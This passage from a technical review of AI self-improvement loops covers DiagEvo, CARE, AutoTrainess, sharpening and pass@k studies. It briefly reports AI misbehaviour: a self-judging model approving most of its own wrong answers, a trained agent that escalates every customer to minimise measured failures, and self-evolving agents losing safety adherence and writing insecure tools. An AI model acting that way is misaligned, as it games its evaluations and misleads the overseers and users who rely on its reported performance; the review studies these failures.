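Wei and colleagues instead count only task data as external. They describe DiagEvo as working without external task resources because it is given no example questions, documents or difficulty targets to train on. Under this definition, DiagEvo can use outside models, and their 600 labelled questions don't count, since the solver never trained on them.

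The strictest standard comes from research on correcting single answers. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys that research up to May 2024 and separates intrinsic correction from correction with outside information. Correction is intrinsic if the same model writes, criticises and revises the answer without outside information. A search engine, a code interpreter, a stronger model's comments and fine-tuning on examples of good feedback all count as outside information. Applied to a repair loop, this standard would require the model itself to produce all the problems, grades, diagnoses and repairs. DiagEvo would fail it because of its diagnostician.

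The survey found no convincing case of intrinsic correction on general tasks, only on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. Correction also worked well with reliable outside feedback, and it worked after fine-tuning, often on more than 100,000 examples. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the weak point was the feedback, because models could revise their answers once they had a reliable account of what was wrong. The models in the survey are now old, and later training experiments such as Critique-GRPO produced more favorable results for self-critique.

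The survey's standard for a fair comparison is its most useful part for an audit. If the model has outside information when it corrects an answer, it should also have had that information, as far as possible, when it wrote the first one. RARR, a system from 2023, checked answers against web pages, but the model had written those answers without web access, so some of the improvement may have come from the web rather than from the act of correcting. A code interpreter is an exception because it has nothing to run until the model has written a program. Self-Refine's weak first prompts, discussed earlier, fail this standard. The advice to compare targeted training data with equally good ordinary data follows from the same standard.

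### Seven questions to ask of a loop

An auditor can go through a loop in order and ask where the problems, reference answers, error categories, diagnosis, repair, acceptance rule and decision to stop came from. The problems, answers and categories set the target, meaning what counts as a failure. The diagnosis and repair are content. The acceptance rule and the decision to stop are selection, because they determine which repairs are kept.

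The table lists the answers to these questions for four published systems and for the fully rule-based loop imagined earlier for arithmetic problems. "Self-rewriting" is the experiment in which Fan and colleagues had a model edit its own weights.

| Who supplied it | DiagEvo | *Programming with Data* | *EvalRx* | Self-rewriting | Rule-based loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems (target) | A challenger model trained in the loop | A language model, from textbook-level documents | Public benchmarks | Researchers | Author |
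| Reference answers (target) | None in training; the solver's majority vote | The same documents | Public benchmarks | Researchers | Author |
| Error categories (target) | Outside diagnostician | Researchers | Claude Code | The model | Author |
| Diagnosis (content) | Outside diagnostician | A language model that sees the right answer | Claude Code | The model | Author's tests |
| Repair (content) | Challenger's questions, solver's answers | A language model that the paper doesn't name | Claude Code | The model | Author's lookup table |
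| Acceptance rule (selection) | Researchers, using 600 labelled questions | Researchers, using the test that supplied the failures | Researchers' thresholds; a person approves weight changes | The model, after a hidden test by the researchers' software | Author's threshold |
| Decision to stop (selection) | Researchers, after seven rounds | Researchers, after one round of patches | Fixed stopping rules, or a person | The model, within the researchers' limits | Author's rule |

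Self-rewriting comes closest to the strict standard, because the model found the fault, wrote the edit and decided whether to submit it. But the researchers supplied the problems and grades it worked from, and in the more successful version the model saw the result of their hidden test before deciding.

To measure how much an outside contribution mattered, researchers have to change who or what supplied it. In DiagEvo, Wei and colleagues tried a much larger diagnostician, which added only about a point, so a strong outside diagnostician is not the main source of the gains. No solver diagnosed itself, so it is still unknown whether the loop needs an outside diagnostician at all.

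Choosing which round to keep contributed about as much. Qwen3-8B's mathematics score peaked at 72.3% in round five and fell to 71.4% by round seven, and the researchers used the labelled questions to identify and keep the better version.

The rule-based loop needs no other model and, once running, no people, so it meets the autonomy condition of Yang and colleagues. Yet the model contributes only its answers. The loop's author sets the target, including any right answers that the checker wrongly rejects, and supplies the content. If the lookup table offers a calculator for arithmetic slips and nothing for misread problems, the model will get a calculator, even though misreading was the more common fault. The author also chooses the selection rule. The prompt that asks for a list of conditions would pass a rule that requires a net gain but fail one that forbids regressions.

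Another author could turn the same model and the same failures into a quite different system. The author does all of this shaping before the loop starts, so a definition that counts only ongoing human work leaves it out.

### Whether selection alone can decide the outcome

Someone who only approves or rejects a model's proposals can still determine the direction of the result, even when the model wrote every change. Suppose a model proposes 20 changes to its own prompt. Ten would each make its answers 5% longer, ten would each make them 5% shorter, and none affects accuracy. A judge who prefers short answers keeps the ten that shorten them, and the answers end up 40% shorter ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), while a judge who prefers detail keeps the other ten, and the answers end up 63% longer.

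Choosing one of $K$ candidates supplies at most $\log_2 K$ bits of information. A loop that picks the best of eight repairs in each of ten rounds therefore gets at most 30 bits from its selector, enough to single out one of about a billion sequences of repairs. The reference answers in the 2023 self-correction tests also acted only as a selector, yet self-correction produced a gain with them and a loss without them.

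An acceptance rule can only select from the repairs the model proposes, though. If the right repair is never among them, someone else has to supply it.

An engineer can measure the effect of selection by saving the rejected repairs and applying a different selection rule to all the proposed repairs. This works for only one round, because the model bases later proposals on the repairs kept earlier. To measure the effect over more rounds, the engineer has to rerun the loop with the new rule.

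### CARE, a loop in commercial use

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) are unusually open in *CARE* about what their loop gets from outside the model. CARE trains a customer-service agent for a food-delivery business in seven regions, including Brazil, Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was already doing the job, and the developers wanted to replace it with a cheaper model of their own, CARE-31B. To make it, they first fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model with 31 billion weights, on about 15,000 filtered conversations from the existing service.

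From then on, CARE-31B learns from its own mistakes. It serves some of the customers, and an outside frontier model continuously inspects its conversations. One pass ranks the suspicious conversations, another analyses them, and an independent reviewer challenges the analysis. The inspectors can't see which model version wrote a conversation or how earlier graders scored it.

The outside model then decides what caused each confirmed failure. If the company's written instructions, a tool or the judge was at fault, the case never reaches training and somebody repairs that component. This keeps CARE-31B from learning to work around a broken tool.

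If the model was at fault, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision, and GPT-5.6-Sol writes the smallest possible correction. The correction may use only information that was available to CARE-31B at that moment. In one example, a tool had reported an order as "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The correction may delete that unsupported claim, but it may not insert a status that became available later. A separate verifier has to accept the correction before it is used for training.

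CARE-31B doesn't train on the corrected text. It writes a fresh answer at the point of the mistake, and a frozen copy of the same model reads that answer along with the diagnosis and the correction. Training then moves the model's token probabilities towards those of the informed copy. The loss at each token is

$$\ell_t = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{v \in S_t} q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}\Bigr),$$

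where $p_t$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a token, $q_t$ is the informed copy's probability, and $S_t$ contains the 32 tokens that the informed copy considers most likely. Suppose the informed copy gives a probability of 0.8 to a token that starts an order lookup, while the model in training gives it 0.2. That token adds $0.8 \log 4 \approx 1.1$ to the sum, and training reduces the loss by raising the 0.2. Where the correction makes no difference, the two sets of probabilities nearly agree and the loss is close to zero.

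Each new version handles 559 simulated cases based on the company's current rules. To pass, it has to leave the simulated order in the right state, so claiming to have issued a refund isn't enough. The outside model inspects the same conversations for failures. If $A$ is the percentage of cases passed and $R$ is the percentage with a confirmed failure, the combined score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[A + (100 - R)].$$

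A version can replace the current one only if its $S$ is at least as high, a live comparison with GPT-5.4 supports the change, and a person approves it.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed failures | Combined score | Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0, before the loop | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.0 |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.9 |
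| V3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.1 |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.3 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | 96.10 | |

The last two differences in satisfaction are small enough to be chance, so CARE-31B appears to have caught up with GPT-5.4. Its median reply is 27.7% faster, and replacing GPT-5.4 completely lowers the serving cost per order by 70.5%. That figure doesn't include the cost of the outside model's inspections and repairs.

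The fall in confirmed failures is harder to interpret, because the same inspection procedure finds the mistakes that CARE-31B trains on and counts the mistakes in the final test. The cases are different, but any quirk in the procedure affects both. Part of the fall could therefore come from CARE-31B learning to avoid what this particular procedure flags. Customer ratings don't depend on the procedure, and they improved too, although there were few ratings in the early periods.

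### What CARE gets from outside

The acceptance rule had a large effect on which model the company ended up with. V2, V4 and V5 each scored lower than the previous version on one of the two tests, but they passed because the rule depends only on the average score. A rule that required both scores to hold or improve would have rejected all three.

Jiang and colleagues also trained V4 on the same corrections using a common method that teaches a model to prefer the corrected text to the faulty text. The resulting model handed customers over to a human in its first turn. It passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, but its rate of confirmed failures was 1.88%, slightly better than V5's, because it made so few decisions that could go wrong. Anyone choosing between the two models by that rate alone would have picked this one over V5.

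The same experiment used only a few hundred corrections. Fine-tuning directly on the corrected text trained the model to copy the outside model's wording, and damaged it so badly that it called tools without stopping. The loop worked when the model learned through its own probabilities instead, although the substance of each correction still came from outside.

Jiang and colleagues call CARE "self-improving in its weights and training experience, not autonomous". They call it self-improving because CARE-31B supplies the conversations it learns from and acts as its own teacher. They say it is not autonomous because an outside model inspects the conversations, assigns the blame and writes the corrections. Engineers repair faulty components, people may review cases that the inspectors can't settle, and somebody approves every release. The business also keeps changing its rules, regardless of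 the loop's stage.

They place CARE in the middle of the three-level scale of human involvement described earlier, where improvement is automatic and humans control deployment. The boundary is blurry, since no one has to review each correction but someone does review each new version. On a strict reading, Yang and colleagues' definition excludes CARE because of this continuing human work, but it would include the rule-based loop, in which the model does far less.

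The developers use an outside model to diagnose CARE-31B's failures because they think a model judging its own failures would reinforce its errors. This is plausible, but they didn't test having CARE-31B diagnose itself. They also don't report how often the outside model's diagnoses are correct.

### AutoTrainess and the effect of written instructions

Some of an agent's performance can also come from written instructions. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having agents train small language models with and without a written procedure. Each run had one chip, a ten-hour limit and one of seven benchmarks as its target. The agents worked on four base models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights.

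The procedure divides each round into planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging. It fixes the training software and supplies scripts for common jobs. After each evaluation, the agent must summarise 15 random examples and classify the main failures as problems with the data, the training or the prompt format. It may not train on benchmark questions, and it may not decide that it has finished unless somebody has set a target score. People therefore supplied the error categories and the stopping rule, while the agent diagnosed the failures and chose the repairs.

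On the combined PostTrainBench test, the untrained models averaged 7.5 and the official instruction-trained versions averaged 51.1. The last column below shows the extra gain from the procedure as a share of the total gain over the untrained models.

| Agent | Without the procedure | With the procedure | Procedure's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 | 23% |
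| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 | 62% |

The weaker agent got most of its improvement from the written procedure, while GPT-5.4 got most of its improvement without it. Two agents are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense if stronger models have already learned more about how to train a model. The same instructions could then be essential for one agent and nearly redundant for another, so auditors of a loop have to record which agent ran it as well as the instructions it was given.

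Removing one part of the procedure at a time gave odd results. These scores are for GPT-5.4 training Qwen3-4B.

| Version of the procedure | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 32.6 |
| Without the data instructions | 29.1 |
| Without planning and logging | 24.1 |
| Without the evaluation instructions | 24.0 |
| Without the training instructions | 20.2 |
| No procedure at all | 26.7 |

In three of the four cases, removing one part of the procedure gave worse results than using no procedure at all. The drops from removing each part separately add up to 33 points, but the whole procedure adds only about six, so the drop from removing a part doesn't measure what that part contributes. One likely reason is that the parts depend on each other. For example, without the evaluation instructions, the share of the agent's evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. Yu and colleagues give no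 margins of error for these scores, so chance may also explain some of the differences.

AutoTrainess is a weak example of self-improvement because GPT-5.4 remains unchanged, and the small models that improve get their diagnoses and most of their training plan from a much stronger model.

### Defect or safeguard

The argument against outside shaping starts from the reasons Yang and colleagues give for building these loops: expert data is expensive and human feedback is limited. A loop that depends on people can run only as fast as they work, and it may stop improving at about their level. Wei and colleagues similarly treat dependence on outside examples and documents as a limitation of earlier self-play systems.

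A loop that takes its diagnoses from a stronger model may also just be an indirect way of copying that model. CARE-31B ended with fewer confirmed failures than GPT-5.4, the model it replaced, but this doesn't rule out copying because the newer GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the corrections. Jiang and colleagues don't report how GPT-5.6-Sol would have scored on the same test, so CARE-31B may not have outperformed the model it learned from.

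The argument for using outside information is that a loop needs some source that doesn't share the model's mistakes. Zhou's model illustrates the risk, because it learned to approve nearly all of its own answers even though most were wrong. The *EvalRx* developers hope their system will eventually improve its own diagnostic methods, but they likewise want someone outside it to set the acceptance rule, so that the system can't redefine success.

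Much of this disagreement goes away once target, content and selection are considered separately. The case for outside control is strongest for the target and for selection, where a mistake that the model shares with its grader can pass through every round. It is weaker for content. With reference answers available, Critique-GRPO did almost equally well whether the model or GPT-4o wrote the critiques. This one result comes from mathematics and science problems that a checker could grade, but it suggests a model can sometimes write its own repairs if something reliable decides which ones worked.

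Outside content also weakens a claim of self-improvement more than anything else does. A model that finds and repairs its own faults has done something impressive, even if people chose the problems and set the acceptance rule. But if a stronger model finds the faults and writes the repairs, the result mainly shows that the weaker model can be taught. An engineer who only needs a better model has no reason to care where the repairs came from, apart from the cost and the risk of depending on a supplier.

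However, influences from outside the model can also be inaccurate, so they need testing as much as the model does. Checkers sometimes reject right answers, judges favour certain styles, and an incomplete set of instructions hurt GPT-5.4 more than it helped.

Jiang and colleagues suggest letting CARE-31B write its own corrections while an outside model still handles inspection, attribution and verification. This could be a good test of how much outside content matters. If the gains held up, the outside model would be needed only to find faults and judge repairs, and the word "self" would describe CARE much more accurately.

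## Running more rounds and finding where gains stop

The first round of a repair loop usually fixes the easiest failures. Suppose a model fails 40% of its problems, and each round fixes a fifth of the remaining failures. The first round raises the success rate by eight percentage points, but the tenth raises it by only about one, which is too small to distinguish from luck on a test of 100 problems. The tenth round's actual gain would probably be even smaller, because failures that survive nine rounds are harder to fix than those fixed earlier.

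One advantage of later rounds is that the loop can train on correct answers the earlier model couldn't produce, because the repaired model solves problems it used to fail. How long this continues depends on how the loop identifies correct answers.

### What a model can gain from its own grading

A loop with no checker and no reference answers can improve a model only if the model's grading adds something to its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation–verification gap, which is how much better a model's answers become after its own grading has filtered them. For a model $f$ that writes answers and a model $g$ that grades them, the gap is

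$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\bigl(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\bigr) - J(f).$$

$J(f)$ is the average true score of $f$'s answers, and $\hat{u}_g$ is the grade that $g$ gives an answer. The function $w$ turns each grade into a weight, for example 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ stands for the answers that pass the filter. In a self-improvement loop, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose the model itself was the judge in the earlier training-set example. Its filtering raised the share of right answers from 30% to 63%, so the gap is 33 percentage points. If it had accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero no matter how many answers it wrote.

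A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement. In the example, it is 33 of a possible 70 points, or 47%. For the model to benefit from a positive gap, training must also reproduce the filtered answers. If training falls short of them by $\varepsilon$ points, the guaranteed gain is only the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

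Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question and grading each answer once. On mathematics, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. With the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to pretrain the model. The gap widened with a stronger grader and narrowed with a stronger writer, presumably because the stronger writer's remaining errors were harder to spot.

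There was almost nothing to gain on some tasks. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models on factual questions and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

| Weights | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gap in points | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

A model that doesn't know a fact can do little to check it. Sudoku is different, because anyone can check a finished grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes. Only the largest model could use this, and filtering nearly tripled its accuracy. A task that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

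Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle of writing, grading and training on grade-school word problems, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all model sizes. With a cruder method that used only the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", the gap was nearly gone after one round. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap allowed because they had also learned to write answers in the required format, which had nothing to do with grading.

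Combining graders can widen the gap somewhat. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three grading methods each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it to 3.7. The wider gap gives the loop more to learn from, but combining graders still adds no outside information.

### A later test on facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate the result for factual questions. They trained eight open-weight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

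Commercial models show a similar gap for facts they have seen only occasionally. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for its own answers, 87% of the answers it approved would be right.

These results probably wouldn't hold for a model's own mistakes, because the model already finds those plausible, whereas the researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test. Filtering also can't help when the right score for a game never comes up. The results are therefore compatible with the tiny gaps Song and colleagues found, although they suggest that factual gaps depend on how well a model has learned the facts.

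When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still approved the old one. In a repair loop, a model that has just learned a correction may therefore be a poor judge of whether an answer contains the error.

### Sharpening

Training a model on its own output can't create information the model didn't already have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how it can still help. A model writes one token at a time, so finding the full response to which it assigns the highest likelihood can be extremely hard, but computing the likelihood of an existing response is easy. The model can therefore write many responses, keep the most likely one, and train on it, so that it later produces such responses on the first attempt.

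Huang, Block and colleagues call this sharpening. In its simplest form, the aim is a model $\hat{\pi}$ that answers each question $x$ with

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\, \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives to response $y$. Other versions replace this probability with the model's confidence or its written grade. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 responses often beat the usual shortcut of taking the most likely token at every step.

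A milder form raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives 87%, 11% and 2%. Accuracy rises from 50% to 87% if the first answer is right, but falls from 30% to 11% if the second is. So sharpening helps only where the model's most probable answers tend to be right, and elsewhere it makes the model more confident in wrong answers.

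*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gave the sharpening account its most striking support. It used a sampling procedure that favours whole responses to which the model assigns high probability, without further training or a checker. A single answer sampled this way from a base model was about as accurate as one from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate. This suggested that reinforcement learning might mostly be a compute-intensive way to sharpen the base model's output distribution.

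Later tests limit that conclusion. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used the same reinforcement learning procedure and changed only the reward. A small Qwen model rewarded for right answers scored about 67% on a mathematics benchmark and stayed there. The same model peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6% when it was rewarded for responses it already assigned high probability.

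The collapse came from a bias towards short responses. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so a careful 1,000-token solution whose tokens each have a 99% probability is less likely overall than a ten-token guess whose tokens each have a 50% probability. When Mittal and colleagues left the end-of-response token out of the reward and kept the length fixed, the final score was 60.0%. On harder competition problems, with a stronger model, rewarding right answers beat every kind of sharpening, and the sampling methods did worse than ordinary sampling.

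Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that power samplers don't do what their theory describes. In one sampler, 64 parallel attempts ended up sharing only six distinct beginnings. A much simpler method, which periodically kept the most likely partial answers and dropped the rest, reproduced most of the benefit. Training models to match the sharpened probabilities closely produced noisy gains, and only for some models and tasks.

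Sharpening is thus a good explanation for gains on problems a model can nearly solve, but a poor one for gains on hard problems. Rewards for right answers carry information that the model's own preferences don't.

### Finding rare right answers

That information is most valuable when right answers are rare. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 64 attempts is

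$$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 0.73.$$

A checker can find that success among the failures, and the loop can train on it. A majority vote would almost certainly pick a wrong answer. The next table gives the chance of at least one success for other success rates and numbers of attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
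| 2% | 15% | 73% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A second round can produce right answers to problems the first round missed. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 2%, perhaps because the model practised on similar ones, 64 attempts will probably include a right answer, where before they rarely did. But if the model never solves a problem, it has nothing from that problem to train on in any round, however good the checker is. Its success rate on that problem can rise only through what it learns elsewhere.

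### Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve

Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning moves a problem out of the bottom row of that table. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A gain in pass@1 means the model is more accurate on a single try, while a gain in pass@256 means it solves problems it had failed 256 times in a row.

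Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

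Training can raise a model's accuracy on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose the original model solves an easier problem in 20% of attempts and a harder one in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But over 256 attempts, the original model has a 92% chance of solving the harder problem at least once, while the trained model never solves it.

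Lucky guesses could explain some of the original models' late successes, since faulty reasoning can still end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to 25 word problems that the original model rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guess would have to pass every test.

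The researchers also found that the original model already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, and that six reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, however, enabled the weaker model to solve problems it could not solve before. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

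Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, partly confirm this. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They attribute this to the weakness of GRPO described earlier, that the model learns nothing from a group of wrong answers. Such groups are most likely on the problems that most need a new approach.

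Their remedy starts by giving the model 256 attempts at each problem. They then pick ten problems that it solves only after many attempts and ten that it just fails to solve, and fine-tune it on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20. Next, they train it with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems chosen for their difficulty, and they run this cycle three times. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the original models, and single-attempt accuracy also improved.

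So a little outside help can make previously unsolved problems solvable, and reinforcement learning can then make the new approach reliable. Because the help came from a teacher, the result fits the earlier finding about stronger models' solutions, but it is weaker evidence that a model can extend its abilities by reinforcement learning alone.

Cai and colleagues, however, cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what models could solve. Talwar and colleagues found that a modest amount of sharpening, which trains a model towards its own likely responses, raised pass@k, although in theory sharpening should make the model's answers less varied.

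Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If training raises a success rate from 0.01% to 50%, the ability will almost always look new in a test with 256 attempts, because the original model had only a 2.5% chance of showing it. A test with 100,000 attempts would show that training made an existing ability more reliable. The difference hardly matters to someone who asks the question once, since the original model would almost never have answered correctly. It does matter for predicting whether more rounds will help, because a loop can build only on successes it has a realistic chance of finding.

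The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion weights, and most of the tests involve a single written answer. So the experiments don't establish where gains would stop for much larger training runs, or for agents that act and observe the results.

### Bringing in new information

The rule that self-training can't create information applies only to a closed loop, which takes in nothing from outside the model. Running a program shows what it does, a document can supply a fact the model never learned, and an experiment can reveal something nobody knew. Once results like these enter the loop, the model's original knowledge no longer limits its gains.

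The kind of outside information determines which problems it can help with. A checker identifies which of the model's answers are right, so it helps with a problem the model solves 2% of the time but not with one it never solves. A document or a teacher's solution can help with both, because it supplies content the model was missing. An error message provides more than a checker but less than a full solution, since it describes a fault but usually leaves the model to work out the repair.

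In the survey of 1,250 papers described earlier, Chen and colleagues rank checking signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that higher-ranked signals go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. This finding is a judgment about a varied literature, but it fits the experiments above, where loops do well on mathematics and code, which a program can check, and worse on tasks it can't.

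More outside data doesn't always improve results. Wei and colleagues list scores for three self-play systems that use documents or human-written examples. With Qwen3-4B, these systems averaged 49.9% to 52.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for R-Zero, which uses neither. With the larger Qwen3-8B, one of the document-based systems beat R-Zero by only 0.1 points. The comparison is rough because the scores for the three systems come from another paper. DiagEvo scored higher still without documents or examples, so how a loop chooses its practice questions can matter as much as where they come from.

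When a loop's score levels off, an engineer can examine the model's answers to find out what to change. If the model gets many problems wrong in all 64 attempts, the loop probably needs a teacher, a tool or easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. If right answers are common but the model's grading doesn't favour them, the loop needs a better grader. If the checker keeps rejecting right answers, it needs repair, and the model may still be improving.

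### How more rounds can make a model worse

A loop that continues past this point can make results worse. In experiments by Song and colleagues, pass@k rose from round to round for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, which means the answers were becoming less varied. They suggest that the model failed to recognise rare right answers and so converged on common wrong ones. Yue and colleagues saw a similar decline in pass@256 during training, even though their checker could recognise rare right answers.

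This can happen quickly with sharpening. Suppose the right answer to a problem has a 2% probability and a single wrong answer has the other 98%. If one round of sharpening squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, the right answer's probability falls to 0.04%. The chance of getting it at least once in 64 attempts drops from 73% to under 3%, so a checker added after that round would probably have no right answer to find.

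R-Zero has a related problem. It rewards its challenger most for questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree. These questions should be hard enough to be useful, but the majority answer may well be wrong. If 50% of the answers share one mistake and 35% are right, the question looks ideal, but its pseudo-label will usually be the mistake, and taking more votes makes this more certain. Over the rounds, as the questions got harder, the pseudo-labels that the solver trained on became less accurate.

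Wei and colleagues say that performance in this kind of unguided self-play can level off or decline, which is partly why DiagEvo has a filter.

A model that judges its own answers can also drift. In the self-play study by Zhou described earlier, the judge came to approve 94% of the model's answers while only about 20% were right, so the loop's own record would have looked like steady progress. Even if the judge approved every right answer, it must have accepted more than nine in ten of the wrong ones.

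In their audit of 114 studies, Chen and colleagues point out that scores from different rounds aren't comparable if the judge changes between them. Suppose a model's accuracy stays at 40% and its judge passes 90% of right answers in every round. If the share of wrong answers that pass rises from 20% to 50%, the approval rate rises from 48% to 66% even though the model hasn't improved. An engineer can detect this change in the judge by having every new version grade the same few hundred answers, already known to be right or wrong.

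Safety can also weaken over rounds, because a test of task performance doesn't measure it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) documents this in agents that change themselves as they work. As they accumulated memories of past tasks, some followed their safety training less often, and some wrote and reused tools with security flaws. A lesson such as "finish the task without asking questions" might raise an agent's success rate but also make it more willing to carry out a harmful request. To guard against this, every acceptance test should include requests the model should refuse and compare the results with the original version's, so that small losses don't build up unnoticed.

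### Better models and better improvers

Even a loop that avoids all of these problems may not be getting better at repair, and the size of its gains isn't enough to tell whether it is. In a simple example from Chen and colleagues, any improver gains 0.1 from one starting system and 0.8 from another, although both systems start with the same score. If an early improver works on the first system and a later improver works on the second, the later one looks eight times as good, even though the two are equally effective.

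It is just as easy to mistake shrinking gains for a decline in the improver. An improver might add eight points in its first round and three in its fifth because few failures are left by then, even if it has become much better in the meantime.

The comparison described at the start avoids both mistakes by giving an early and a later improver the same starting system and budget. Chen and colleagues call it a swap test. If the early improver adds eight points and the later one adds twelve, the procedure has improved, at least for that starting system. Both improvers have to start from identical copies, because two systems with equal scores may differ in how easy they are to repair.

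Many studies instead compare a loop that can change its improver with one that keeps it fixed. This measures whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run. But the two loops soon work on different systems, so the comparison doesn't directly test an early improver against a later one. This is one reason only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver met the standard of a swap test.

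A better improver may still not lead to accelerating progress, because further improvements also get harder to find. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI development as a contest between these two effects and summarises it in one number,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit left after testing, review and other bottlenecks, and $\sigma$ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise research productivity by 10%, but only 60% of that benefit remains and the next gain is 8% harder to achieve. Then $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect of each gain fades over later development cycles. If the potential benefit were 15% instead, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$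 would be 1.125 and the effect would grow.

In this model, more money, people or computers can speed up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the process is self-reinforcing. A value of $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ above one also may not last, because $\sigma$ tends to rise as the easier discoveries run out. The model is purely theoretical, and using it would require estimates of all three quantities over several development cycles.

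### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine a long run with an attempt at a swap test. They work at Weco AI, which builds AI research agents that repeatedly edit a given program to raise its score on a given performance measure. Their system, AIDE², applies this process to the agent's own code.

Weco's commercial agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed changes to the code of a stripped-down agent based on Gemini 3 Flash. After each change, the new version worked on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget. It could see one set of scores as it worked, but the system used a separate, hidden set to decide whether to keep the change. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the commercial agent,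 which people had developed over two years.

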